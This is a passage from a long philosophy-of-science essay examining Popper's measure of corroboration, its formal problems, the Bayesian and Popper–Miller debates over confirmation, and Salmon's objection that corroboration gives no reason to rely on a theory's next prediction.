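The proof depends on how probable the evidence would be if each hypothesis were false. Under Formality, only the hypotheses' probabilities matter, so we can assume that the bold and cautious hypotheses can't both be true. The evidence has a total probability of 0.1, of which the cautious hypothesis accounts for 0.05 and the bold one for 0.01. The probability of the evidence is therefore 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, if the cautious hypothesis is false, and 0.09/0.99, or about 0.091, if the bold one is false. Since both hypotheses entail the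 evidence, but it would be less probable if the cautious one were false, the Weak Law of Likelihood gives the cautious hypothesis the higher score. Sprenger shows that the same happens for every pair of this kind, so the exception that Weak Informativity requires can't exist.

Strong Informativity conflicts with a different pair of conditions. Screened-Off Evidence requires that unrelated evidence make no difference to the score. If a scientist tests whether a high pitch makes voices easier to recognise and also records when her participants arrive, the arrival times should not affect the hypothesis's score. Irrelevant Conjunctions requires that adding an irrelevant claim to a hypothesis that entails the evidence never raise the score.

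To see the conflict, suppose that a bold hypothesis scores higher than a cautious one when both raise the probability of the evidence from 0.08 to 0.8. Now suppose that a second pair, one equally bold and one equally cautious, both entail the evidence and raise its probability from 0.1 to 1. Adding unrelated evidence with a probability of 0.8 multiplies both figures by 0.8, giving 0.08 and 0.8, and by Screened-Off Evidence the scores stay the same. So the bold hypothesis must score higher in the second pair too. But by Formality, any hypothesis with the same probabilities must get the same score as this bold one, including the cautious hypothesis with an unrelated claim attached. That conjunction would then score higher than the cautious hypothesis alone, which violates Irrelevant Conjunctions.

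Popper can't easily reject the conditions in this second proof, because Sprenger derives Screened-Off Evidence and Irrelevant Conjunctions from Popper's own list. He could more easily reject the first result, because Sprenger derives the Weak Law of Likelihood from Popper's conditions only for hypotheses that were equally probable beforehand, while the proof applies it to hypotheses that weren't. Hamblin's formula gives both hypotheses the same score, which satisfies Weak Informativity but violates the Weak Law of Likelihood.

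Sprenger thinks that giving up the conditions on content would remove what distinguishes corroboration from ordinary support. This seems too pessimistic about Strong Informativity, which requires extra credit for the less probable hypothesis in some case where both hypotheses make the evidence equally probable. Popperians have little reason to give credit for untested content. They can say that more content makes a theory easier to test, and that the theory earns credit for it only by passing those tests. They would then have to withdraw any suggestion that a bold theory deserves a better score just for being bold.

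### Laws with zero probability

All these examples used hypotheses with a positive probability, but Popper held that universal laws have a logical probability of zero. Rowbottom argues in *Popper's measure of corroboration and P(h|b)* (2013) that if Popper was right, his measure is inapplicable, and that Popper's definition of testability in terms of content has a similar problem.

Popper had seen part of the difficulty. Textbooks define p(e|h) as the probability of *e* and *h* together divided by the probability of *h*, which for a law would be zero divided by zero. Popper constructed his own axioms for probability, which give p(e|h) a definite value even then. If we accept them, we can calculate a score for a law, but the law's content has no effect on the score. When p(h) is zero, the last term of the denominator disappears and only the severity formula is left. Every law that entails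 a result with a probability of 0.1 then scores about 0.82, and adding the chicken and the egg makes no difference, because the combination also has a probability of zero. The condition that Popper kept to penalise irrelevant additions therefore has no effect on the scores of the theories he cared about most. Content, measured as 1 − p(h), is also 1 for every law, so by this measure all laws are equally testable.

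In 1967 Popper suggested another way to compare the content of laws, based on how many observations it takes to refute them. Two points always lie on some straight line, so refuting the hypothesis that an object moves in a straight line takes at least three observations. Refuting the hypothesis that it moves in a circle generally takes four. Popper's measure gives the first hypothesis a content of 1/3 and the second a content of 1/4. The measure can rank laws that all have a probability of zero, but it doesn't measure how well they have stood up to tests.

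### Good's weight of evidence

The statistician I. J. Good took up Popper's problem in 1960 and found that several measures could serve as a degree of corroboration. One was the weight of evidence, the logarithm of p(*e*|*h*)/p(*e*|¬*h*), where ¬*h* is the denial of *h*. Good argued that this was essentially the only choice if the formula could not explicitly include the probability of the hypothesis.

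With logarithms to base 10, a weight of 1 means the evidence is ten times as probable if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Scientists can add up the weights from several tests, provided the results are independent both if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. In the example above, the cautious hypothesis gets about 1.28 and the bold one about 1.04, so weight of evidence doesn't favour boldness either.

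It is also hard to calculate, because ¬h covers every alternative to the hypothesis, including those nobody has thought of. To weigh the 1919 eclipse result, astronomers would have had to say how probable a shift of about 1.75 arcseconds was if general relativity was false, which depends on every other possible theory of gravity. Popper's formula has the same problem because p(e) depends partly on p(e|¬h).

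Sprenger uses a coin to show that even when we know the alternatives to a hypothesis, its degree of corroboration depends on which of them we include. Suppose the hypothesis is that the coin is fair, and 100 tosses produce 53 heads. If every possible bias is equally probable, this result is about 6.7 times as probable if the coin is fair as if it is biased. Much of this advantage comes from comparing the fair coin with absurd alternatives, such as a coin that lands heads 99 per cent of the time. If we consider only coins that land heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, the factor drops to about 1.5. Against the alternative that fits best, a coin that lands heads 53 per cent of the time, it is about 0.84, so the fair coin does slightly worse.

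Sprenger would therefore give up Formality and compare a hypothesis with a stated list of alternatives, perhaps only with the one that performs best. Good had anticipated this approach with a measure made up of several numbers instead of one, but Sprenger thinks Good's measure is unhelpful in scientific practice. One drawback of comparing a hypothesis with its best-performing rival is that, after the tosses, someone can nearly always find a bias that fits the results better than a fair coin does. Researchers would therefore have to fix the list of alternatives in advance.

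### Does it help to insist on sincere tests?

Popper imagined a friendly critic congratulating him on having solved the problem of induction with his formula. The mistake would have been understandable, because the formula gives values similar to those from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for the probability that a law will pass its next test. According to Popper, a law that says a certain result always occurs has a degree of corroboration of n/(n + 2) after passing *n* severe tests. Laplace's rule gives (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten tests, Popper's figure is about 0.83 and Laplace's is about 0.92.

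Popper replied that the formula measures corroboration only if *e* reports the results of sincere attempts to refute the hypothesis with the most severe tests scientists could design. He admitted that this requirement is informal, but added that believers in induction also rely on an informal requirement, to take all the available evidence into account.

This helps against people who choose their evidence, and Popper was right not to call the resulting score corroboration. But it doesn't make the formula give bolder hypotheses higher scores. If scientists sincerely try to refute both the bold and the cautious hypothesis with the same severe test, and both pass, the bold one still scores 0.83 and the cautious one 0.86.

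The reply may help more with irrelevant conjunctions. People who look for bands of light behind two slits aren't trying to find out whether the chicken came first. Popper had argued that if a prediction doesn't depend on some part of a theory, its failure doesn't count against that part, and it seems fair to add that its success doesn't count in favour of that part either. A Popperian could then refuse to apply the formula to the wave theory combined with the claim about the chicken, and would no longer need a condition that penalises improbable hypotheses. But the degree of corroboration would then depend on which parts of a theory the testers had really put at risk, and not only on the three probabilities. Scientists would have to judge which parts those were before they calculated anything, and the result would depend mostly on that judgement.

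### Comparing theories without a number

Scientists can make many comparisons between theories without a formula. General relativity has passed the tests that Newton's theory passed, and it also accounts for Mercury's orbit and the eclipse measurements, which Newton's theory does not. It is therefore better corroborated, and scientists can see this without knowing the probability of either theory. Popper made much the same point about these theories, allowing that both might have a probability of zero. Scientists can also tell that an exact prediction was riskier than a vague one about the same quantity.

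Comparisons of corroboration fail when theories have passed different tests in different fields. It is hard to see what could settle whether general relativity is better corroborated than the theory that germs cause disease, but scientists hardly ever need to choose between them. The lack of a numerical measure matters more to people who want to require a minimum degree of corroboration before they rely on a theory. They can't say how many easy tests are worth one hard test, so they have to name the particular tests a theory must pass.

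## Does science need a theory of confirmation?

A scientist can test a theory, drop it if it fails and keep it for now if it passes, without putting a number on its degree of corroboration. Popper thought science needs no more than this. Most philosophers of science have disagreed, because scientists also seem to judge how strongly the evidence supports a theory, which a record of past tests doesn't settle. Popper and his followers answered that scientists don't want probable theories, and that evidence couldn't make a theory probable anyway.

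### Content and probability

A more exact claim has more content than a vaguer one but can't be more probable, as the two claims about starlight showed. Popper concluded that scientists who want theories with a lot of content can't also be aiming for high probability.

Popper's argument rules out only the aim of finding theories that are probable from the start, which is less than he wanted to show. Scientists could still want theories that were improbable before anyone tested them and are probable now. For example, before a lottery with a million tickets is drawn, the statement that ticket 714,302 will win has a probability of one in a million, so it has almost as much content as a statement can have. After the organisers announce that number, its probability may be 0.99 or more.

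Popper was still right that probability can't be the only aim, because the vaguer version of a claim remains at least as probable as the more precise one, however much evidence comes in. Believers in confirmation have to add that scientists want informative theories as well as probable ones, and few would object to that.

### Must a law have a probability of zero?

The lottery example assumes that evidence can raise a theory's probability. Popper denied this for universal laws because he thought their probability is zero from the start. Under Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities, no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

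"All swans are white" implies that the first swan is white, that the second is, and so on, so it can't be more probable than all these statements together. Suppose each swan has the same probability of being white, say 0.99, whatever the colours of the others. The probability that a hundred swans are all white is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. For a thousand swans it is about 0.00004, and for infinitely many it is zero.

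Colin Howson, a philosopher in the department Popper had founded at the London School of Economics, replied in 1973 that a law's probability doesn't have to be zero. His co-author Peter Urbach wrote in the British Society for the Philosophy of Science's obituary, *Colin Howson (1945-2020)*, that this removed "an essential plank" from Popper's philosophy. In a textbook chapter on confirmation, Earman and Salmon identify the main assumption to attack as the one that the swans' colours are independent of each other. Making that assumption means deciding in advance that a thousand white swans are no guide to the colour of the next one, which comes close to assuming that nobody can learn from experience.

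Popper answered that rejecting independence means assuming something like a causal connection between the swans. But probabilities can depend on each other without any causal connection. If we draw a ball from an urn, put it back and draw again, the first draw doesn't affect the second, but it gives us information about what is in the urn.

Dropping independence isn't enough to keep the probability of a law above zero. In one of Carnap's systems, the probability that the next object has a certain property rises from 1/2 to 2/3 after one success and to 3/4 after two. Yet the probability that all *n* objects have the property is 1/(n + 1), which still approaches zero as *n* grows. To avoid this, we have to assign the law a probability directly, such as 0.01, and divide the other 0.99 among the alternatives. The probability calculus allows us to do this or to start at zero. Earman and Salmon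 point out that zero is not the sceptical choice it may seem, because if "All swans are white" has a probability of zero, then "Some swan is not white" has a probability of one.

The argument may still work for a more limited purpose. Contessa, in *Popper On The Logical Possibility Of Universal Laws*, challenged two of its three assumptions. *In defence of Popper on the logical possibility of universal laws* (2006) replies that Popper was attacking only the view that a hypothesis's degree of confirmation is its logical probability. To refute this view, he needs only some laws to have zero logical probability on any finite evidence. If scientists are right to regard even one such law as well supported, its degree of support can't be its probability. This seems correct, but it doesn't refute most Bayesians. They treat probabilities as degrees of belief, revised by Bayes' theorem, and a person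 can believe in a law to a degree above zero.

### White chalk and black ravens

Popperians can also point to the paradoxes that philosophers ran into when they tried to define confirmation. The philosopher Carl Hempel started from the idea that a hypothesis gains support from its positive instances, so that a black raven supports "All ravens are black". But this hypothesis is logically equivalent to "Everything that isn't black isn't a raven", and a piece of white chalk is a positive instance of that. Evidence for a hypothesis shouldn't depend on how the hypothesis is worded, so the chalk seems to support "All ravens are black" too.

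Popper's answer comes from his demand for sincere tests, since nobody who picks up a piece of chalk is trying to find a white raven. Bayesians accept that the chalk may give some support, but say that how much depends on how the observer found it. Earman and Salmon credit this approach to Haim Gaifman and Paul Horwich. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 ravens and a million other things that aren't black. Either all the ravens are black or 100 of them are white, with a probability of 0.5 each. If we pick a raven at random and it is black, the probability that all ravens are black rises to about 0.526. If we pick something at random from the things that aren't black and it isn't a raven, the probability rises only to about 0.500025. The black raven raises the probability about a thousand times as much because a search among ravens was much more likely to find a counterexample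 if there were any. Popper prefers some tests to others for a similar reason, but Bayesians derive it from the probabilities.

Nelson Goodman's paradox is harder to deal with. A thing is "blite" if it is black and someone examines it by the end of 2030, or if it is white and no one examines it by then. Every black raven examined so far is blite, so the birds that seem to support "All ravens are black" also seem to support "All ravens are blite". But the second hypothesis implies that ravens first examined in 2031 will be white. Popper thought this exposed a contradiction. If both hypotheses start with a probability above zero, a long enough run of successes should make the next success nearly certain for each, but they can't both be right about a raven first examined after 2030.

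Earman and Salmon answer that the theorem doesn't fix how many successes each hypothesis needs. Until the end of 2030, every black raven raises both probabilities by the same factor. If "black" started out a hundred times as probable as "blite", it stays a hundred times as probable until the first new raven of 2031 refutes one of them. Bayesians avoid the contradiction, but they can't explain why "black" should start out more probable. Popper has the same problem, since both hypotheses have passed the same tests and his severity formula gives them the same score.

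Philosophers also disagreed about when evidence for one statement supports another. Two plausible principles together imply that any evidence supports any claim. The first is that evidence supports any theory that predicts it, and the second is that evidence for a theory also supports whatever follows from that theory. For example, the theory that it is raining in Oslo and the Moon is made of cheese predicts rain in Oslo. A report of rain there would therefore support the theory, and so also the claim that the Moon is made of cheese.

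Bayesians give up the principle that support passes to everything that follows from a theory. Earman and Salmon show why with a chess tournament in which ten players have equal chances of winning. Five players are women, of whom three are seniors from out of town and two are local juniors. The men are two local seniors, two juniors from out of town and one local junior. When we learn that a woman has won, the probability that the winner is from out of town rises from 0.5 to 0.6, and so does the probability that the winner is a senior. But the probability that the winner is either a senior or from out of town falls from 0.7 to 0.6, even though that claim follows from each of the other two.

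### The Popper–Miller argument

This possibility is central to a later attack on confirmation. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability*, Popper and Miller (1983) were willing to suppose that theories have positive probabilities and that evidence can raise them, but they denied that any such increase is inductive.

Any hypothesis *h* is logically equivalent to the combination of two statements, "*h* or *e*" and "*h* or not-*e*". If both are true, *h* must be true, because *e* and not-*e* can't both hold. Suppose somebody draws a ball at random from ten balls numbered 1 to 10. Let *h* be the hypothesis that the ball is number 1 or 2, and let *e* be the evidence that its number is 5 or lower. Then *h* entails *e*, with p(*h*) = 0.2 and p(*e*) = 0.5.

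| Statement | True for balls | Probability before | Probability after learning *e* | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 1, 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 |
| *h* or *e* | 1 to 5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| *h* or not-*e* | 1, 2, 6 to 10 | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.3 |

The changes in the probabilities of the two parts always add up to the change in the probability of *h*. The probability of "h or e" changes by 1 − p(h or e), which is never negative. The probability of "h or not-e" changes by −(1 − p(e))(1 − p(h|e)), which is never positive and is zero only if *e* was already certain or makes *h* certain.

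Popper and Miller concluded from this arithmetic that evidence never gives inductive support, even when it makes a hypothesis more probable. The statement "h or e" follows from *e*, so its rise to certainty is deductive. They took "h or not-e" to be everything in *h* that goes beyond *e*, because it is exactly what we must add to *e* to get *h*. Evidence always counts against this part unless it proves the hypothesis.

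### What goes beyond the evidence?

Critics have mostly objected to the claim that "*h* or not-*e*" is the part of *h* that goes beyond *e*, which they can do without disputing the arithmetic. Richard Jeffrey made this objection in 1984. If *h* is a law and *e* reports its first *n* successes, the part that goes beyond *e* seems to be the claim that all later cases will also be successes. That claim follows from *e* and "*h* or not-*e*" together, but not from either alone.

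Suppose a coin is either fair or has heads on both sides, with a probability of 0.5 each. Let *e* be "the first toss is heads" and *h* be "the first two tosses are heads". When the first toss lands heads, the probability of *h* rises from 0.625 to about 0.83. The probability of "*h* or not-*e*" falls from 0.875 to about 0.83, as the theorem requires. But the probability that the second toss is heads rises from 0.75 to about 0.83, so the evidence has made a prediction about something nobody has observed yet more probable.

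Popper and Miller replied to such examples in 1987. They accepted the facts but said that the examples always involve some overlap in content. Here, "the first toss is heads" and "the second toss is heads" both imply "at least one toss is heads", so the evidence proves part of what the prediction implies. *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction*, on the website Intellectual Mathematics, objects that this changes the subject. The theorem already implies that evidence can't raise the probability of a statement without such an overlap, but the critics were asking whether "h or not-e" captures what goes beyond the evidence. Popper and Miller also challenged their critics to define the extra content better. That is fair, but a wrong definition would undermine their proof even if nobody has a better one. And whatever we call the support in the coin example, a gambler who accepts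 those starting probabilities should be willing to bet on heads for the second toss at shorter odds after seeing the first land heads.

Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, attacked the other half of the argument, the claim that support for "h or e" is purely deductive. He compared two cases with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In the first, the evidence raises the probability of "h or e" from 0.7 to 1 and lowers that of "h or not-e" from 0.8 to 0.6, so the probability of *h* rises by 0.1. In the second, the probability of "h or e" rises only from 0.9 to 1 while that of "h or not-e" falls by the same 0.2, so the probability of *h* falls by 0.1. The logical relations can't explain why the evidence makes one hypothesis more probable and the other less. Eells concluded that the size of the increase for "h or e" is an inductive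 matter, even though deduction guarantees that its probability ends at 1.

### Why Bayesians also value risky predictions

If confirmation is possible after all, believers in it can claim to explain something that Popper only laid down as a rule. Bayes' theorem implies:

p(h|e) / p(h) = p(e|h) / p(e)

The left side is the factor by which the evidence multiplies the probability of the hypothesis. When the hypothesis entails the evidence, p(e|h) is 1 and the factor is 1/p(e), so more surprising predictions raise the hypothesis's probability more when they succeed. A successful prediction that had a probability of 0.05 multiplies the hypothesis's probability by 20, for instance from 0.01 to 0.2. The soothsayer's prediction, with a probability of 0.9, multiplies it by only about 1.1.

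If we call this factor *r*, Popper's formula for the severity of a test equals (r − 1)/(r + 1), which is 19/21, or about 0.90, for *r* = 20. This value rises with *r*, so Popper's formula and Bayes' theorem always rank successful tests in the same order. Refutation also fits into the Bayesian scheme as an extreme case, because the probability of a hypothesis that entails *e* drops to zero if *e* turns out to be false. When an irrelevant claim is added to a theory, a Bayesian can let the evidence raise the probability of the enlarged theory without raising that of the added claim.

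Known facts cause the same trouble here as in Popper's formula. The discrepancy in Mercury's orbit was already known by 1915, so p(e) and the factor were both 1. Jeffrey and Daniel Garber suggested that Einstein's confidence rose in 1915 because he learned that his theory implied this known fact. Earman and Salmon doubt this explanation. If historians found a manuscript showing that Einstein saw the implication immediately, as he was writing down his equations, we would still think that Mercury's orbit supported his theory, even though he would have had nothing left to learn.

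### Reichenbach's two objections

Bayesians can account for refutation, but Reichenbach thought Popper could not do so without using probability. Norton describes two objections that Reichenbach raised in 1935, when Popper's book was new.

One objection, which arose over Dayton Miller's ether-drift readings, is that the refuting observation is itself uncertain. Suppose a theory implies that an instrument will detect nothing, and physicists are 95 per cent sure that it has detected something. The theory's probability can then be at most 0.05, which is not zero. Popper's answer was that scientists decide to accept an observation report, somewhat as a jury reaches a verdict, and can reopen the case later. Once they have accepted the report, the theory's falsity follows by logic alone. But jurors have to consider how likely a witness is to be mistaken, and physicists can hardly avoid making the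 same sort of judgement about an instrument.

Reichenbach's other objection is that scientists make a judgement of probability when they choose which theory to work on after a refutation. They could replace the failed theory with any of a huge number of new ones, most of them hopeless, but they work on the one that seems most promising. Popper could say that they should choose the conjecture that rules out the most and explains both the old successes and the new failure. These demands eliminate many candidates without any appeal to probability, but they still leave far too many. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers looked for another planet because they knew that planets pull on one another. They could have invented a new force that acted only on Uranus and made it just as testable, but nobody would have wanted to spend years looking for its effects. It seems to me that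 a Popperian can call the astronomers' choice a guess, but has more difficulty explaining why it was sensible.

### Evolution and climate change

Norton's main complaint is that Popper's account doesn't describe what successful scientists do. He thinks this is easiest to see when scientists have to defend their field against sceptics, as they do with evolution and climate change.

Darwin made little use of prediction in *On the Origin of Species*, where the word occurs only seven times. He first argued by analogy, comparing natural selection with the way pigeon breeders alter their birds, and then claimed that his theory was the best explanation of many facts about living things. The US National Academy of Sciences defended evolution in a 2008 book that gave a prominent place to *Tiktaalik*, a fossil intermediate between fish and land animals whose existence biologists had predicted. But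 in the chapter on the evidence, the Academy inferred the theory from fossils, anatomy and DNA, and described the evidence as so strong that scientists no longer question whether evolution has occurred. Norton observes that this claim is much stronger than Popper would allow for a theory that has merely survived its tests so far.

A Popperian can reply that the same evidence is also a record of tests that evolution could have failed. DNA comparisons came a century after Darwin and could have produced a family tree quite unlike the one biologists had drawn from anatomy. Fossil hunters could have found mammals in rocks older than the first fish. As Mercury's orbit showed, even a known fact can be a hard test of a theory, whether or not scientists call it a prediction. This is a good answer about evolution, but it doesn't justify the Academy's near certainty.

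Climate science is a harder case for Popper. The 2021 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, drew on more than 14,000 publications, and Norton found a single passing mention of Popper in its nearly 2,400 pages. The IPCC rates its confidence in a finding from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. Where it can, it also gives a probability, using terms such as "very likely" (90 to 100 per cent) and "virtually certain" (99 to 100 per cent). The panel calls it "extremely likely" that human influence is the main driver of upper-ocean warming since the 1970s.

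Popper accepted probabilities of events, such as a run of heads, but this is a probability of a hypothesis. Popperians could treat it as a summary of expert opinion and say that the science is in the tests behind it. But governments want to know how far they can trust the conclusion, and a list of tests helps them only if they can infer something from it. Wesley Salmon raised this objection about predictions in general.

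Popperians can also say that Norton has described how scientists argue without showing that they are entitled to argue that way. He points out that scientists have known about Popper's advice for decades, have almost universally ignored it and don't seem to have suffered. But that is an argument from the past success of induction, and Hume said that past success could not justify induction. If Norton's case rested on this argument alone, it would beg the question.

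### Induction without a general rule

Norton's material theory of induction is another answer to Hume. He blames the problem on the assumption that all good inductive inferences follow universal rules. If they did, we would need to justify the rules, and the regress would begin. He claims instead that each inference depends on particular facts about its subject. Darwin, for example, needed no general rule about analogies to reason from pigeon breeding to nature. He could rely on the facts that pigeons, like other animals, inherit traits, and that both breeders and natural conditions can affect which animals survive to pass them on.

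Those facts also need support, which comes from other evidence and facts. Norton describes a mature science as a large tangled network in which every statement is supported by other parts of the network, and no single principle supports the whole. He argues that the network involves neither a harmful circle nor an endless regress.

Popperians may wonder how different this is from their own view, since they also rely on facts about pigeons, which they treat as background knowledge. With enough such facts, the step from breeding to nature may even be deductive. But Norton thinks there is evidence for these facts, whereas Popper regards them as further conjectures that nobody has yet refuted. Norton's view is closer to how scientists talk. However, a sceptic who doubts that observed cases are any guide to unobserved ones will doubt every link in the network, so it isn't obvious that dividing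 Hume's question into thousands of smaller ones answers it.

### Words and substance

Part of this dispute is about the word "confirm". Mayo (2018), in *Taboos of Induction and Falsification*, explains that it can mean either raising a hypothesis's probability or making it high. Popper's die example showed that evidence can raise a hypothesis's probability without making it high, so he was right that corroboration can't be the same as high probability. But many Bayesians use "confirm" to mean raising the probability, and for any hypothesis whose probability starts above zero, Popper's severity score is positive exactly when the evidence raises that probability. Popper and these Bayesians could agree about which results count in a theory's favour while using different words.

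The initial probabilities were harder to agree on. Suppose two scientists give a theory initial probabilities of 0.01 and 0.5. They then see three independent results, each ten times as probable if the theory is true as if it is false. Their probabilities rise to about 0.91 and 0.999, so they agree fairly well. Earman and Salmon note that evidence often brings people's probabilities closer in this way. But someone who started at zero would still be at zero, and the probability calculus can't show that this person has made a mistake.

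Howson, who helped revive Bayesian reasoning in philosophy, accepted this. In *Hume's theorem* (Howson, 2013), he argued that the probability calculus fully supports Hume's case against induction. He regarded the laws of probability as rules of consistency, like those of deductive logic. People can use them to work out how evidence should change their existing beliefs, but not to prove that they started with the right ones.

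Neither Popper nor a Bayesian of this kind solves Hume's problem. The Bayesian makes an assumption that nobody can prove, states it openly as an initial probability, and can then say how probable a theory is given the evidence. Popper refused to make the assumption, so he could never say that passing every test made a theory more likely to be true.

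## Does surviving tests give a reason to rely on a theory's next prediction?

Popper never said that passing tests makes a theory more likely to be true, yet he advised people to act on the theories that had stood up to tests best. Wesley Salmon, an American philosopher of science, first argued at a London conference in 1965 that Popper couldn't consistently hold both positions. Popper replied in 1974 that Salmon had understood him "fairly well", and endorsed an answer by John Watkins, his colleague at the London School of Economics. Salmon concluded that their disagreement wasn't just over words, and he answered both men in 1981.

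Salmon began with the example of a boy holding a helium balloon on an aeroplane. A physicist across the aisle predicted that the balloon would move forward when the plane accelerated. Several adults doubted it, and a stewardess bet him a miniature bottle of Scotch that he was wrong. The balloon moved forward. The prediction satisfied the boy's curiosity, refuted the theory that everything free to move goes to the back of an accelerating plane, and won the physicist his bet. Salmon was mainly interested in cases like the bet, where someone has to act before knowing the result.

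### Why a good record is not enough

Salmon's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Reports of observations describe the past and present. By themselves they imply nothing about the future.
2. To deduce a prediction from them, we have to add a general statement, such as a scientific law.
3. We can exclude any general statement that observations have refuted. But endlessly many others fit everything observed so far, and they disagree about the future.
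4. If we were free to pick any of these, we could predict anything. A rational prediction therefore needs a rational basis for picking one.
5. Popper's basis is corroboration, which only reports on past tests.
6. Nothing about how two theories will do in future follows from a report on how they have done so far.

He concluded that Popper had given no rational basis for acting on one theory's prediction instead of another's. He was asking only for some reason to prefer one of them, not for a guarantee. In effect, he was raising Hume's problem of induction against Popper's own solution to it.

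Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", the model for the "blite" ravens, illustrates the third step. A thing is grue if someone examines it by the end of 2030 and it is green, or if no one examines it by then and it is blue. Suppose that in December 2030 a jeweller is deciding whether to pay in advance for emeralds from an unopened seam. She will get green stones if all emeralds are green, but blue ones if all emeralds are grue. As with the ravens, both hypotheses have passed the same tests. By changing the date and the second colour, she could make endlessly many more hypotheses with the same record, which together predict stones of every colour.

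Salmon's argument applies even when one theory is better corroborated than its rivals. "All emeralds are green" and "All emeralds are grue" seem equally well corroborated, and a Popperian might hope to find a better measure of corroboration that favors the first. Even then, its better record would be a fact about emeralds already examined, and nothing about unexamined emeralds would follow from it.

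### Predictive content and predictive import

Before 1968, Salmon assumed that a theory's degree of corroboration was partly a claim about its future performance, which would have made corroboration a form of induction. Popper and Watkins told him that it made no such claim. He accepted this and restated his objection using a distinction between predictive content and predictive import.

A statement has predictive content if it implies something about the future. A notice asking people not to smoke has no predictive content, because it doesn't state anything, but it may well affect whether anyone smokes in the room. Salmon called this kind of influence predictive import. "Theory A has passed harder tests than theory B" has no predictive content either. But the rule "When you have to act, use the better-corroborated theory" has a great deal of predictive import, because it determines which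 predictions people act on. Salmon wanted to know what makes it a good rule.

The comparison with the notice is a little loose, because a notice can change what happens, whereas Popper's rule mostly changes what people expect. But Salmon's question doesn't depend on the comparison. Popper had written that corroboration statements "motivate and justify" a preference for some theories, and Salmon disputed only that they justify it.

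Popper therefore faces a dilemma. If a theory's record is a reason to expect its next prediction to come true, science uses induction. If it isn't, science gives no guidance about which prediction to act on.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in *The "Corroboration" of Theories* (1974) that when scientists accept a law, they are recommending that others rely on it. If surviving severe tests didn't even suggest that a law would survive later ones, including the "test" of being put to use, he thought science would be unimportant. Scientists could not tell anyone which laws were safe to use, nor, on Popper's view, which were true or even probable. A Popperian might accept that science gives no such guidance and point to Popper's distinction between people of action and theoreticians, who make predictions to test their theories and can learn a lot from a false one. Putnam objected that this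 takes science out of the setting in which it arises, where people are trying to change and control the world.

"Unimportant" is too strong, because people value explanations they never put to use. But a Popperian who treats every application of a theory as one more test has little to offer the people who rely on the theory. If a bridge collapses, that may well refute the engineer's theory, but the people crossing wanted to know beforehand whether the bridge would hold.

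### Preferring a theory without relying on it

Popper distinguished relying on a theory from preferring it. He said we should not rely on any theory when we act, because nobody can show that any theory is true or reliable. But we should prefer the best-tested theory, because it looks best in the light of critical discussion, and he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion.

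The distinction makes sense. Someone who has to cross a river by one of two old bridges can prefer one without trusting it. But she prefers it because she thinks it is less likely to collapse, and Popper can't give a similar reason for preferring a theory. Salmon asked what the best-tested theory is supposed to be best *for*. A critical discussion that looks only at past performance might show which theory explains most, but not which will predict best. He added that if no method of prediction has any rational justification, people who believe in Chinese fortune cookies can also say that nothing is more rational than their method.

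Popper then tried starting from the proposed action instead of the theory. Before we act, we want our plan to survive criticism, and critics will use the best-tested theories they have, so a plan that ignores those theories will fail. This describes how sensible people deliberate, but it doesn't explain why critics of a medical treatment should use modern medicine and not phrenology, the old doctrine that the shape of the skull reveals character. Popper anticipated this question and replied that we should adopt critical methods that have withstood severe criticism. He was defending the rule by applying it again, this time to methods of criticism, which leads to the kind of regress he had accused believers in induction of starting.

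Watkins defended the rule differently. He thought that if an agent has to act on one of two incompatible hypotheses, and the possible gains and losses favor neither, it is rational to choose the better-corroborated one because the agent "has nothing else to go on". Salmon replied that the agent could also toss a coin, choose the hypothesis with fewer letters, or choose the one that comes first alphabetically. Watkins must have meant that the agent has no other *rational* basis, but this assumes that corroboration is a rational basis, which is what he had to show. Reichenbach had used his example of the fisherman to defend induction in much the same way, though corroboration was meant to replace induction.

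If corroboration only breaks ties, the smallest difference in price between two options should outweigh it. Suppose a well-tested hypothesis implies that only drug A will cure a patient, and an untested one implies that only drug B will. If the drugs cost the same, Watkins's argument favours drug A. If drug B is a penny cheaper, there is no longer a tie, and Watkins has given the patient no reason to pay the extra penny for drug A. Nearly everyone would pay it, because they take the tests as a reason to expect drug A to work.

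Frederick (2020), in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*, agrees that Popper slipped into a form of induction, and would drop the advice to act on the best-tested theory. He thinks reason permits people to act on that theory, since it may be true, but also to act against it, since it may be false. Scientists act against a theory whenever they try to refute it, because they are trying to bring about something it rules out. In one of Frederick's examples, Edison made an electric light that scientists had declared impossible.

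This is consistent with Popper's logic, but it abandons the practical advice. Frederick points out that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies has many ways to do it without jumping out of a tenth-storey window, but he doesn't explain why she should choose one of them. The obvious reason is that she expects the law to hold, but he has given her no grounds for expecting that.

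### Reasons for believing a theory

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, three of Popper's followers, Watkins, Volker Gadenne and Alan Musgrave, each reintroduced a form of justification that was meant to be compatible with Popper's criticism of induction. Musgrave's version is the most relevant here. He defends critical rationalism, the Popperian view that rationality lies in criticising conjectures instead of justifying them, but he thinks Popperians need an account of when it is reasonable to believe something. Gadenne argued that if they reject every kind of justification, believing a proposition is no better justified than believing its opposite, which is scepticism.

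Musgrave (2006), in *Responses*, separates the act of believing something from the thing believed. It is reasonable for children to believe in Santa Claus because their parents told them about him, and to leave supper for him on Christmas Eve, although he doesn't exist. Their parents' word is a reason for believing, but not a reason why the belief is true or probable. In the same way, Musgrave says, failing to refute a theory is a reason to think it true for the time being, though it doesn't show that the theory is true. Hume's argument shows only that we can't prove our theories true or probable, so on this view it doesn't make believing them unreasonable.

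The answer also covers predictions. If it is reasonable for the jeweller to believe that all emeralds are green, it is reasonable for her to expect green stones from the new seam. The endless supply of rival theories doesn't worry Musgrave. He argues that "You cannot believe an undreamt-of hypothesis," so people have to choose among the theories they have.

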